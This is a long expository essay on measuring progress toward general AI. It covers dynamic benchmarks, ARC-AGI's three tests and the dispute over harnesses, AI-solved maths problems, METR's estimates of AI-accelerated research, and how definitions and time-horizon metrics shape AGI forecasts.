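Some researchers have tried to build tests that stay difficult as models improve. In a dynamic benchmark, people look for cases that the latest model gets wrong and add them to the data for the next round. *Dynabench* (2021), which presents a platform for doing this, cites an earlier project whose goal was a "moving post" for language models instead of a fixed test that would eventually saturate.

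Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, proved that this process can stall after three rounds. Their model makes several generous assumptions:

- A perfect answer is possible in every case.
- In each round, developers train a model whose error rate on the current data is at most ε.
- People can find all of that model's mistakes on the full range of cases that matter.
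- The next round mixes the original data with the mistakes from every earlier round.
- The final system takes a majority vote of the models from all the rounds.

Suppose ε is 1% and the original data represents the full range of cases. The first model is wrong on at most 1% of them. Half the data in the second round consists of the first model's mistakes. The second model is wrong on at most 1% of this data, so it can repeat at most 2% of those mistakes. The two models are therefore both wrong on at most 0.02% of all cases (2% of 1%).

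In the third round, each part makes up a third of the data, so the third model can be wrong on at most 3% of any part. The third and first models are therefore both wrong on at most 0.03% of all cases, and the third and second on at most 0.06%. A majority vote fails only when at least two models are wrong, which happens in at most 0.02% + 0.03% + 0.06% = 0.11% of cases. Three rounds have cut the guaranteed error rate from 1% to about 0.1%. In general, the error falls from the order of ε to the order of ε².

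More rounds may not help because each part of the data becomes a smaller share of the whole. With 20 equal parts, a model can have an overall error rate of 1% and still be wrong on 20% of one part, so it can make mistakes that earlier models had learned to avoid. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds from three up and any weighting of the data, the error in some cases never falls below ε²/8. This floor is one error in 80,000 examples if ε is 1%, and one in 800 if ε is 10%.

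Disputed answers make things worse. Suppose 5% of yes-or-no questions have arbitrary answers. No model can do better than chance on these, so a model will get about 2.5% of all questions wrong for this reason. If it also gets 1% of all questions wrong for ordinary reasons, about 71% of the mistakes people find will be on questions with arbitrary answers. Since the mistakes people find make up half the data in the second round, about 38% of its questions would have arbitrary answers, compared with 5% in the original data.

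The theorem describes a worst case, so Shirali and colleagues also simulated the process on a set of small images and a set of sentence pairs. The errors levelled off above zero in both, even though a perfect score was possible. Runs that started badly tended to stay bad. A more complicated design repeats the three-round process three times and combines the results. This lowers the guaranteed error to the order of ε³ but requires nine rounds of data collection in a fixed order.

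Real projects may keep improving for longer. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) ran 20 rounds, with 550 new examples per round for each method it compared, and stopped there because performance was beginning to level off.

For AGI, the theorem's most important assumption is that ε stays fixed, meaning that developers never find a better way to learn from the same data. In reality they do, and a new method that cut ε from 10% to 1% would lower the floor by a factor of 100. The theorem also concerns hard cases that developers train on. It would not apply to an AGI test whose owners kept the questions secret and replaced them every year, though that test would still have to stay fair and relevant. The theorem is a reason not to expect a steady supply of hard examples to produce progress without new ideas.

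### What happened when researchers re-ran old tests on new data

Fixed tests have held up better than critics expected. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested existing models on new images. Scores fell, but the models' ranking mostly held. If researchers had only been tuning models to quirks of the old images, the ranking should have changed much more.

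The ranking also held on ImageNot, a dataset of web images selected by matching their captions to category names, without the careful human checks used for ImageNet. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, each network design improved on its predecessors by a similar relative amount on both datasets. Years of work on ImageNet, despite its flaws, had produced methods that were also better at recognising other images.

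The institute also reports that mistakes in the answer key do little harm to rankings on a fixed test. If people label images unreliably, the best use of a limited budget is to label many images once rather than a few images several times. Labeling errors tend to lower every model's score in much the same way. But in a dynamic benchmark they can come to dominate the data, because people look for examples that models get wrong.

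In support of the critics, *Position* cites research on a "benchmark lottery", in which the winner depends more on the choice of test than on the method, and other work showing that random variation between training runs can exceed a reported improvement. A large improvement, such as AlexNet's, is still likely to carry over to new data, but the order of several models that score within a point of each other may not.

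Stable rankings are also not enough for some uses of an AGI measure, such as deciding whether a model has reached AGI. Suppose three models score 90%, 85% and 80% on an old test and 78%, 71% and 64% on a new one. A developer looking for the best model would choose the same one on either test. But if a score of 85% or higher counted as AGI, two models would pass the old test and none would pass the new one.

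### When solving the problem was not the goal

The evidence from images concerns a task that people wanted computers to do. A measure can also stay accurate while the thing it measures becomes less valuable. Many mathematicians think this happened to their open problems in 2026.

Open problems seem like an ideal test for AI because mathematicians have already written them, there are no known solutions for a model to memorise, and a computer can check any proof in a suitable formal language. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes Thomas Bloom's online list of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom hoped that clearing away the obscure ones would leave a core of interesting, difficult problems. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the list changed from open to solved, although people had solved some of them years earlier.

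Progress then became much faster. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the results were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. In November a researcher at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with help from the company's Claude models.

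djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, writes that AI, or people relying heavily on it, solved dozens of open problems in a few months, and that this has no precedent in the history of science. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's results included proofs for 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples, which refute a conjecture by finding one case where it fails and may reveal little about why.

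By the count of solved problems, then, AI sped up progress. But *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls solutions to problems on existing lists a "crude metric" of discovery. On 11 September, before most of these results, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had made a stronger objection in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could solve major problems but wrote that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

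Until recently, a mathematician usually had to find a new idea to solve a famous problem. Other mathematicians then discussed the idea, simplified it and eventually taught it to students. Tao and the other medallists worry that AI companies announce solutions too quickly for anyone to extract the methods or credit earlier work. They also fear that a flood of true-or-false answers could use up good problems without producing new ideas.

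A problem can be valuable even to someone who fails to solve it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven. He did not come close to a proof, but he found a pattern in the differences between powers. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. These differences differ by 12, 18 and 24, which in turn differ by 6 each time. Finding this pattern would not add to a count of solved problems.

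More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, but it also drew criticism. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood. Some proofs run to thousands of pages, more than one person can absorb. He regards computer-checked proofs as an addition to mathematicians' tools, even if nobody yet understands them.

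M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results but blames mathematicians for rewarding papers instead. Universities have long counted papers when they hire, and AI has exposed the weakness of that measure by becoming very good at producing them. He thinks it would be strange for mathematicians to complain, since they chose the measure themselves.

AI's solutions can contain ideas as well as answers. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer reports finding one of his own techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and he calls the solutions deeply creative. This is one mathematician's reaction to two papers.

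Someone still has to find those ideas and use them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results, but expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them. He adds that people could also leave the understanding to AI. Whether mathematics stalls depends largely on whether further progress needs people to understand the new proofs. If it does, solving problems faster than anyone can study them may not speed it up for long. If AI can build on its own proofs, mathematicians would lose something by not understanding them, but the discovery of new theorems might not slow.

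In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) suggests giving mathematicians academic recognition for a "motivated explanation" of a result, much as they have received it for solving an open problem. This is closer to what the medallists value, but it is harder to score than a proof, which a computer can check. People have to judge whether an explanation is new and helpful, and they may disagree.

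An agreed measure of AGI could have the same problem if it were based on tests designed for people. When only humans could solve famous problems, doing so was a good sign of understanding, because they had few ways to succeed without it. It may be a weaker sign for AI, even though the proofs are correct. Researchers could check this by tracking how the new proofs are used over the next few years. If mathematicians use their methods in later papers as often as methods from comparable human proofs, the count of solved problems will have remained a better guide to progress than the medallists feared.

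## What happened when one test of general intelligence became widely watched?

ARC-AGI is a series of three tests that François Chollet began in 2019 and that ARC Prize now runs. Leading AI companies report their scores on it, journalists quote them, and thousands of teams compete for its prizes, though it never became a consensus measure of AGI. Its record gives some evidence on whether a visible target speeds up research, and on whether developers end up working on the test instead of the ability it is meant to measure. On the newest version, the best score rose from below 1% to 100% in under eight months. The prizes drew many people to the problem, but the evidence that the test sped up the leading companies is much weaker.

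### Why Chollet wanted to measure learning

AI researchers had usually judged systems by their skill at particular tasks, such as board games. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected that developers can produce skill at a task by giving a system enough practice data or built-in knowledge. Skill at chess suggests that a person could learn other things too, because they had to learn the game, but it doesn't suggest this about a chess program, whose designers may have done most of the learning.

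Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Without its refinements, his formula is roughly

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)]

A task has high difficulty when it differs greatly from anything the system has practised. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a game with a difficulty of 100, so an ordinary test would rate them as equals. Both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge, but one needs 40 units of experience and the other needs 990. Dividing the difficulty by the total of knowledge and experience gives the first system a score of 100/50 = 2 and the second a score of 100/1,000 = 0.1.

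Chollet expected a good measure to speed up research, calling goals and benchmarks some of the most potent drivers of scientific progress. He wanted a "North Star" for work on general intelligence. He also warned that people who optimise for one metric take shortcuts, and that winning systems on Kaggle were often too specialised to use on the real problem. To address this, he proposed a test made of tasks that nobody could practise for.

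### A puzzle and a game

The first two versions of ARC-AGI consist of puzzles with coloured grids. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, each puzzle has a few demonstrations, typically three, that show a grid before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts.

Suppose the first demonstration shows a green ring, and the cells inside it turn yellow. The rule might be to fill the middle of every green shape. But in the second demonstration, a ring with a gap stays empty, so the rule must be to fill only enclosed areas. The test grid might contain several rings, some closed and some open, and the solver has to produce the whole finished grid. This takes no specialist knowledge, only the idea of inside and outside, which small children have.

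ARC-AGI-3 uses games instead. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press one of a few keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. In one game, cd82, the player has a container, some paint and a target picture in the top left corner. One key rotates the container and another dips it in the paint, and the player has to reproduce the picture by turning the container the right way before dipping it.

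ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 played this game in spring 2026. The model had noted by its fourth action that a key rotated the container, and by its sixth that the paint had been applied. It never combined these facts into a plan, and scored 0%. In another game, ka59, it finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets.

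The scoring rewards players for learning quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives this formula for each level that an AI completes:

level score = (human actions / AI's actions)²

The human figure is approximately the median for people who completed the level, and a cap limits the credit for beating it. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. If an AI matches people on the first two levels, needs twice as many actions on the third and then gets stuck, it scores

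(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 25%

An AI that completed all five levels but took twice as many actions as people did would also score 25%, even though it had understood the whole game.

ARC Prize says that humans score 100%. It tried each candidate game on ten members of the public and kept only games that at least two of them completed. The figure therefore means that some untrained people could finish each game, not that an average person could finish them all.

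### How the scores rose

For five years, almost every method did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. In 2020, a contest with $20,000 in prizes drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written steps, and most contestants copied this approach for the next three years. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, reports that scores remained below 20% until 2024. Larger language models did not help much either, although they were improving quickly on other tests.

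In the 2024 contest, a team scored 53.5% with test-time training, which trains a model a little further on each new puzzle's demonstrations before it answers. That December, OpenAI's o3, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power.

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the earlier test's format, but the rules had more steps, and people needed about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. According to ARC Prize (2025), the best commercial model scored 37.6% by the end of that year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 54%, at $31 per puzzle, with outside software that made it check and revise its answers. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% without such software.

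ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026, and scores on it rose fastest of all.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Leading models at launch | 0.26% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% or 100%, depending on the harness |

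The launch figure comes from ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The technical paper, revised in April, lists four models with scores between 0.10% and 0.50%. Most later figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of official scores.

Ability may have grown more steadily than these scores did. On an S-shaped curve like the one in Epoch AI's index, five evenly spaced levels of ability could produce scores of about 0.7%, 8%, 50%, 92% and 99%. Scores that start near zero can therefore barely move for months and then jump, even if models are improving at a constant rate.

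### What the prizes attracted

ARC Prize pays only contestants who publish their code. Their systems have to run offline on limited hardware, so they can't query the leading companies' models. The contest measures progress in open research.

| Contest | Test | Teams | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | 913 | About 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 1,430 | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 1,455 | 24.03% |
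| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 | 8,466 | 91.25% and 72.56% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that teams submitted 98,208 entries in 2026, up from 15,154 the year before. ARC Prize offered more than $2 million and awarded nearly $1 million. Four teams passed the 85% required for the ARC-AGI-2 grand prize, which had gone unclaimed since 2024. *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) names Yi-Chia Chen as the winner. Nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3.

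The team Tufa Labs had the best entry on ARC-AGI-3. In June it had already won a mid-contest prize with a small open-weight model, which anybody can download, that played by writing and running its own code. ARC Prize notes that tools the team had built by hand made the results worse. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another open system, which reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Its agents kept files of the rules they had confirmed and ruled out, and returned to them later in the game. Frieder credits the result to many small engineering decisions rather than one new idea.

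Without such engineering, open-weight models do very badly on ARC-AGI-3, even when they are good at the older puzzles.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (closed) | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small (open-weight) | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version (open-weight) | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Muse Spark Open (open-weight) | 57.5% | 0.42% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on ARC-AGI-2 but are 70 points apart on the other test. A forecaster who used ARC-AGI-2 as a measure of general intelligence would have missed this gap. Part of the gap may come from how closed models handle memory during a game, which also explains Astra's two scores.

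### Why one model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. With both, the model receives a picture of the game, reasons about it and replies with an action. The harnesses differ in what they pass on to the next turn.

The Standard harness passes on only the notes the model wrote in its reply. If the model has worked out that a key rotates a container but hasn't written this down, it has to work it out again. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns. When the record becomes too long, OpenAI's software condenses the older parts, which is called compaction.

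With the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. With the Provider Adapter, it was at least 96.7% at every setting. The best Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the best Standard run, because the model didn't have to repeat its earlier thinking.

The 62.7% score is useful for comparing models under identical, minimal conditions, though it partly measures how well they take notes. The 99.9% score measures the model together with the memory features its developer built for it. People who played the games could remember their own reasoning, so the second set-up is closer to the human test. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

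This dispute had begun in July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI complained that the official test discarded its model's reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% officially, but OpenAI got 38.3% by keeping the reasoning and using compaction. The higher score put the model ahead of Claude Opus 5, which had just set the official record. Chollet replied that software made for the benchmark was not allowed, but general settings available to every customer were fair if testers reported them along with the cost.

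ARC Prize had good reasons to be strict. In tests for its technical paper, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Researchers had built the harness around a few public games, so the result partly reflected their own intelligence. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reported almost full marks for existing models on the public games. These games are easier than the private ones, and ARC Prize does not accept scores on them as official.

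The choice of harness can also change which model ranks first. With the Standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3%, according to Faisal. On ARC Prize's main list, Astra leads by 100% to 97.72%. ARC Prize had planned to use no harness for its official scores but now publishes scores with and without one. The rise in scores from 0.26% to 100% therefore reflects changes in both the models and the rules. With the Standard harness alone, scores still rose from 0.26% to 81.2%.

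### Fewer actions than people

Before the launch, ARC Prize recorded 486 people making 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. It expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games the AI eventually solved, and this difference to keep distinguishing AI from people. That prediction failed within six months, when Astra, using the Provider Adapter, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

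ARC Prize now describes leading models' performance as closer to all or nothing. These models make no progress in a game until they infer its rules, and then they usually play about as efficiently as people do. Systems that act at random still need far more actions.

Astra was much less cost-efficient than the human players. Its best run cost about $340 per game, averaged over the 55 games in that part of the test. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

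ARC-AGI-3 also tests only part of Chollet's definition, because its scores don't account for the knowledge a model has from training. The games leave out language and cultural symbols to make such knowledge less useful, but a model may still have learned general ways to explore and plan from millions of other tasks.

### Did the test cause the progress?

The case that the test sped up progress is strongest for open research. Entries rose more than sixfold in 2026, and the best open score on ARC-AGI-2 nearly quadrupled. Contestants had to publish their methods, so others could build on them. This is close to the combination of shared data, shared code and a common challenge that Donoho thinks speeds up a field. The test doesn't account for all of the improvement, because contestants also had much better open-weight models to start from.

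For the leading companies, ARC-AGI seems to be more a record of progress than a cause of it. Chollet's test and its prizes existed for years before scores rose much, just as the CASP contest had run for two decades before AlphaFold. The breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1 came from reasoning models, which also improved at mathematics and programming. ARC Prize says its test "pinpointed the arrival" of these models, which credits the test with detecting them rather than causing them.

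Companies paid attention to ARC-AGI. Four reported their scores when they released models in 2025, Sam Altman spoke at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI contested its score within months. But this attention did not necessarily change what the companies' researchers did.

Other tests from the same months give mixed evidence. Willison (2026) notes in *GPT-6 Astra* that Astra scored 61 on an index of many benchmarks compiled by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. GPT-5.6 Sol had also scored 61, so the index showed no change in overall ability between two models that were 55 points apart on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set-up. Yet Astra did improve on some demanding tasks. It scored 99.2% on a test of working out what a compiled program does, compared with 68.7% for Sol, and 42.4% on a test of exploiting security flaws, compared with 30.3%.

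One explanation is that ARC-AGI-3 measures an ability that the index mostly misses, such as working out the rules of an unfamiliar system over many steps, which would also help with reverse-engineering a program. Another is that OpenAI prepared its model for games of this kind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a related worry that a test based on Chollet's approach may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. New interactive tasks in a very different format would help distinguish these explanations.

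### Signs of training for the puzzles

There is direct evidence that at least one model had learned from ARC puzzles. Testers give models each grid as numbers, without saying which colour each number stands for. Yet while solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses. ARC Prize concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training.

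A company could produce such data in large amounts without seeing any private puzzles. It could ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style and solve them, check the answers by computer, and train the next model on the successful reasoning. After millions of examples, few private puzzles would be unfamiliar to that model. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with the first two versions, but cannot tell whether companies did it on purpose or how much it raised their scores.

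This kind of training might explain why Inkling 2 Small and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash do so well on ARC-AGI-2 and so badly on ARC-AGI-3, though the games may just be harder for them.

ARC Prize designed the private games in ARC-AGI-3 to differ from the 25 public ones. In spring 2026, leading models kept mistaking the games for Tetris, Pong and other familiar titles, so they had probably not trained much on games like these. There is no comparable evidence on whether later models had trained on similar games. ARC-AGI-3 was famous by then, and a company could have built thousands of them to train its models.

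### AI that speeds up its own development

Scores may also have risen because AI research as a whole sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's test results, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear answers.

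Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimated that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

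METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If that figure is right, AI is adding about 0.7 times the old rate of improvement, and without it Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times the old rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR also found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. ARC-AGI-3 scores began to climb in July.

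If AI was already making research faster, ARC-AGI-3 scores would probably have risen quickly without any prizes. But the study covers only Anthropic, while OpenAI made the largest jump on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate comes from benchmark scores, so it could be too high if Anthropic had started to train harder for benchmarks. METR instead considered the possibility that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

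A doubling of the pace is also far smaller than the rise on ARC-AGI-3. The S-shaped curve may explain some of the difference, and training aimed at such games may explain some of the rest.

### Did the attention narrow research?

The years from 2020 to 2023 fit the stall argument fairly well. One approach won the first contest, most later contestants followed it, and scores hardly changed. In 2024, contestants in the same contest broke this pattern with test-time training, so the shared test did not stop people from trying something else.

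ARC Prize has also tried to reward ideas that score badly. In 2025 it paid $50,000 for the best paper and $25,000 for the best score. The winning paper described a network with 7 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a typical language model. The network solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 but only 8% of ARC-AGI-2, about a third of the top entry's score. Paper submissions rose from 90 in 2025 to 708 in 2026.

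Chollet blames lost time on the industry's enthusiasm for language models rather than on benchmarks. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Results on his own tests make this harder to believe, because systems built on language models have now mastered all three versions, including one he designed around exploration and learning. Another approach might have got there sooner, but none of the alternatives that contestants tried has come close to these scores.

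### After a perfect score

ARC Prize called Astra's September result meaningful progress, but repeated its statement from the launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The test's games have fixed rules and definite endings, and most take a person only a few minutes. Real problems are often open-ended, and there may be no agreed way to tell when they have been solved.

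ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will focus on an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. ARC Prize is also looking for ways to test whether AI can improve itself. Invention and self-improvement will both be harder to score than a game, where a computer can check whether the player has won.

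## Would an agreed measure change forecasts of when general AI arrives?

A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on the forecaster's view of AI progress and on what they take "AGI" to mean. An agreed measure could therefore change the forecast in three ways. It might make "AGI" refer to an easier or harder event, give forecasters better evidence about how fast AI is improving, or speed up research so that the same event comes sooner.

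Of the three effects, only faster research would bring AGI itself closer, and it is probably the smallest. Christiano's best guess was that making AI look a year more advanced brings AGI forward by about six months, whereas a new definition can move the forecast date by decades.

### How far a new definition can move the date

Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to three definitions of AGI. The chance that AGI arrives by a given year is then an average:

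P(AGI by year) = [P(loose definition met) + P(middle definition met) + P(strict definition met)] / 3

| Definition | Median date | Chance of being met by 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 2027 | 90% |
| Middle | 2032 | 50% |
| Strict | 2045 | 10% |
| All three, equally weighted | 2032 | 50% |

The forecaster's stated median is 2032. It moves to 2027 if the field adopts the loose definition, or to 2045 if the field adopts the strict one. The middle definition leaves the median at 2032, but the forecaster can give a narrower range after dropping the other two meanings. In each case, the forecaster still expects the same events in the same years.

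The three effects would usually occur together. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to do nearly all paid work by 2040 and calls this AGI. The field then agrees on a test that the forecaster expects AI to pass in 2033. Better results than expected move the forecast to 2031, and new funding moves it to the middle of 2030. Journalists report that AGI is nine and a half years closer. Seven of those years come from the change in definition, two from better evidence and half a year from faster research. Outsiders could identify the seven years only if someone kept asking the original question about paid work.

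Changes of wording in real surveys have produced larger gaps than these. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Those asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers gave a median date of 2047. Those asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation gave a median of 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second date should not be later than the first, yet it was 69 years later. Grace's team had assigned the two questions at random, so the wording is the most likely cause. People who think about whole occupations may picture particular jobs that seem hard to automate.

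The survey's forecasts also changed from one year to the next, even though the wording stayed the same. A year earlier, the medians had been 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. They fell by 13 and 48 years after a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, so the dates are of little use now, but the gap between the two wordings still shows that a forecast can depend heavily on how the question is worded.

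Even a phrase that seems exact, such as "more than half of all jobs", can mean very different things depending on how jobs are counted. A town might have 60 cashiers and 40 other workers who each have a different occupation. An AI that can only replace cashiers could do 60% of the town's jobs if we count workers, but about 2% if we count occupations.

### What forecasters on Metaculus are predicting

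Metaculus has several questions about general AI, and their resolution criteria describe quite different events.

| Question | What an AI system has to do |
|---|---|
| "Weakly general" AI | Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize; score 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns; do better than about three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam; learn to explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play |
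| "General" AI | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio; assemble a complicated model car; average 90% on MMLU with at least 75% in every subject; solve 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt |
| Long Turing test | Hold its own for at least two hours against expert judges who are trying to expose it |

The model car task matters most when comparing the first two questions. Two forecasters could agree about language models and still give dates for "general" AI many years apart because they disagree about robots. The pronoun test and MMLU are no longer difficult for leading models, so they have almost no effect on the date.

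The long Turing test has the most careful wording. The judges and human participants must all be experts on how AI systems fail, and the participants try to prove that they are human. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants.

But the question resolves only when someone publishes a credible report of such a test. If AI becomes able to pass in March 2027 and nobody organises a test until November 2028, the correct forecast is November 2028. Forecasters therefore have to predict what test organisers will do as well as what AI can do. The "weakly general" question has a similar problem, since the Loebner Prize ended in 2019. An agreed measure with a permanent tester would remove most of this delay, which would by itself move the forecast dates earlier.

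### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters also need evidence of how fast AI is improving. Many use the time horizon, a metric from METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a person. The AI is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes.

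METR starts with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to do the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The AI system then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length. With h for the 50% horizon, t for the length of a task and β for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve has the form

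chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

When t equals h, the chance is 50%. METR finds the horizon for a higher reliability by reading the same curve at a different height. The table uses an invented system with a 50% horizon of five hours and a β of 0.6.

| Required reliability | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour |
| 99% | 1.5 minutes |

Requiring 80% reliability shrinks this system's horizon to a fifth. The ratio depends on how steep the curve is, but Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that the 80% horizon is always much shorter. It describes the 80% horizon as more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

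A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks that are as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The latest measurements are uncertain. According to Metavert, METR's data file gives Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. That interval spans nearly two doublings, or about nine months of progress at the 2025 rate. Claude Opus 4.6 reached around 12 hours in early 2026. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had logged no further update by 6 October, so the best-known trend in AI forecasting does not include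 GPT-6 Astra.

The cause is saturation. In January, METR (2026) had released a larger set of tasks, but the newest models could do all but relatively few of them. Harder tasks are expensive to calibrate because somebody has to spend days or weeks on each one. MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and Epoch AI, tests whether AI can rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code. Its developer Tom Adamczewski says in an Epoch AI podcast that models had mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. One was to rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines, which he guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI. Nobody had timed a person doing it, so a horizon based on such tasks would depend on guesses.

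### How forecasts based on the trend have fared

If the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, a forecaster can turn the trend into a date:

time to reach a target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

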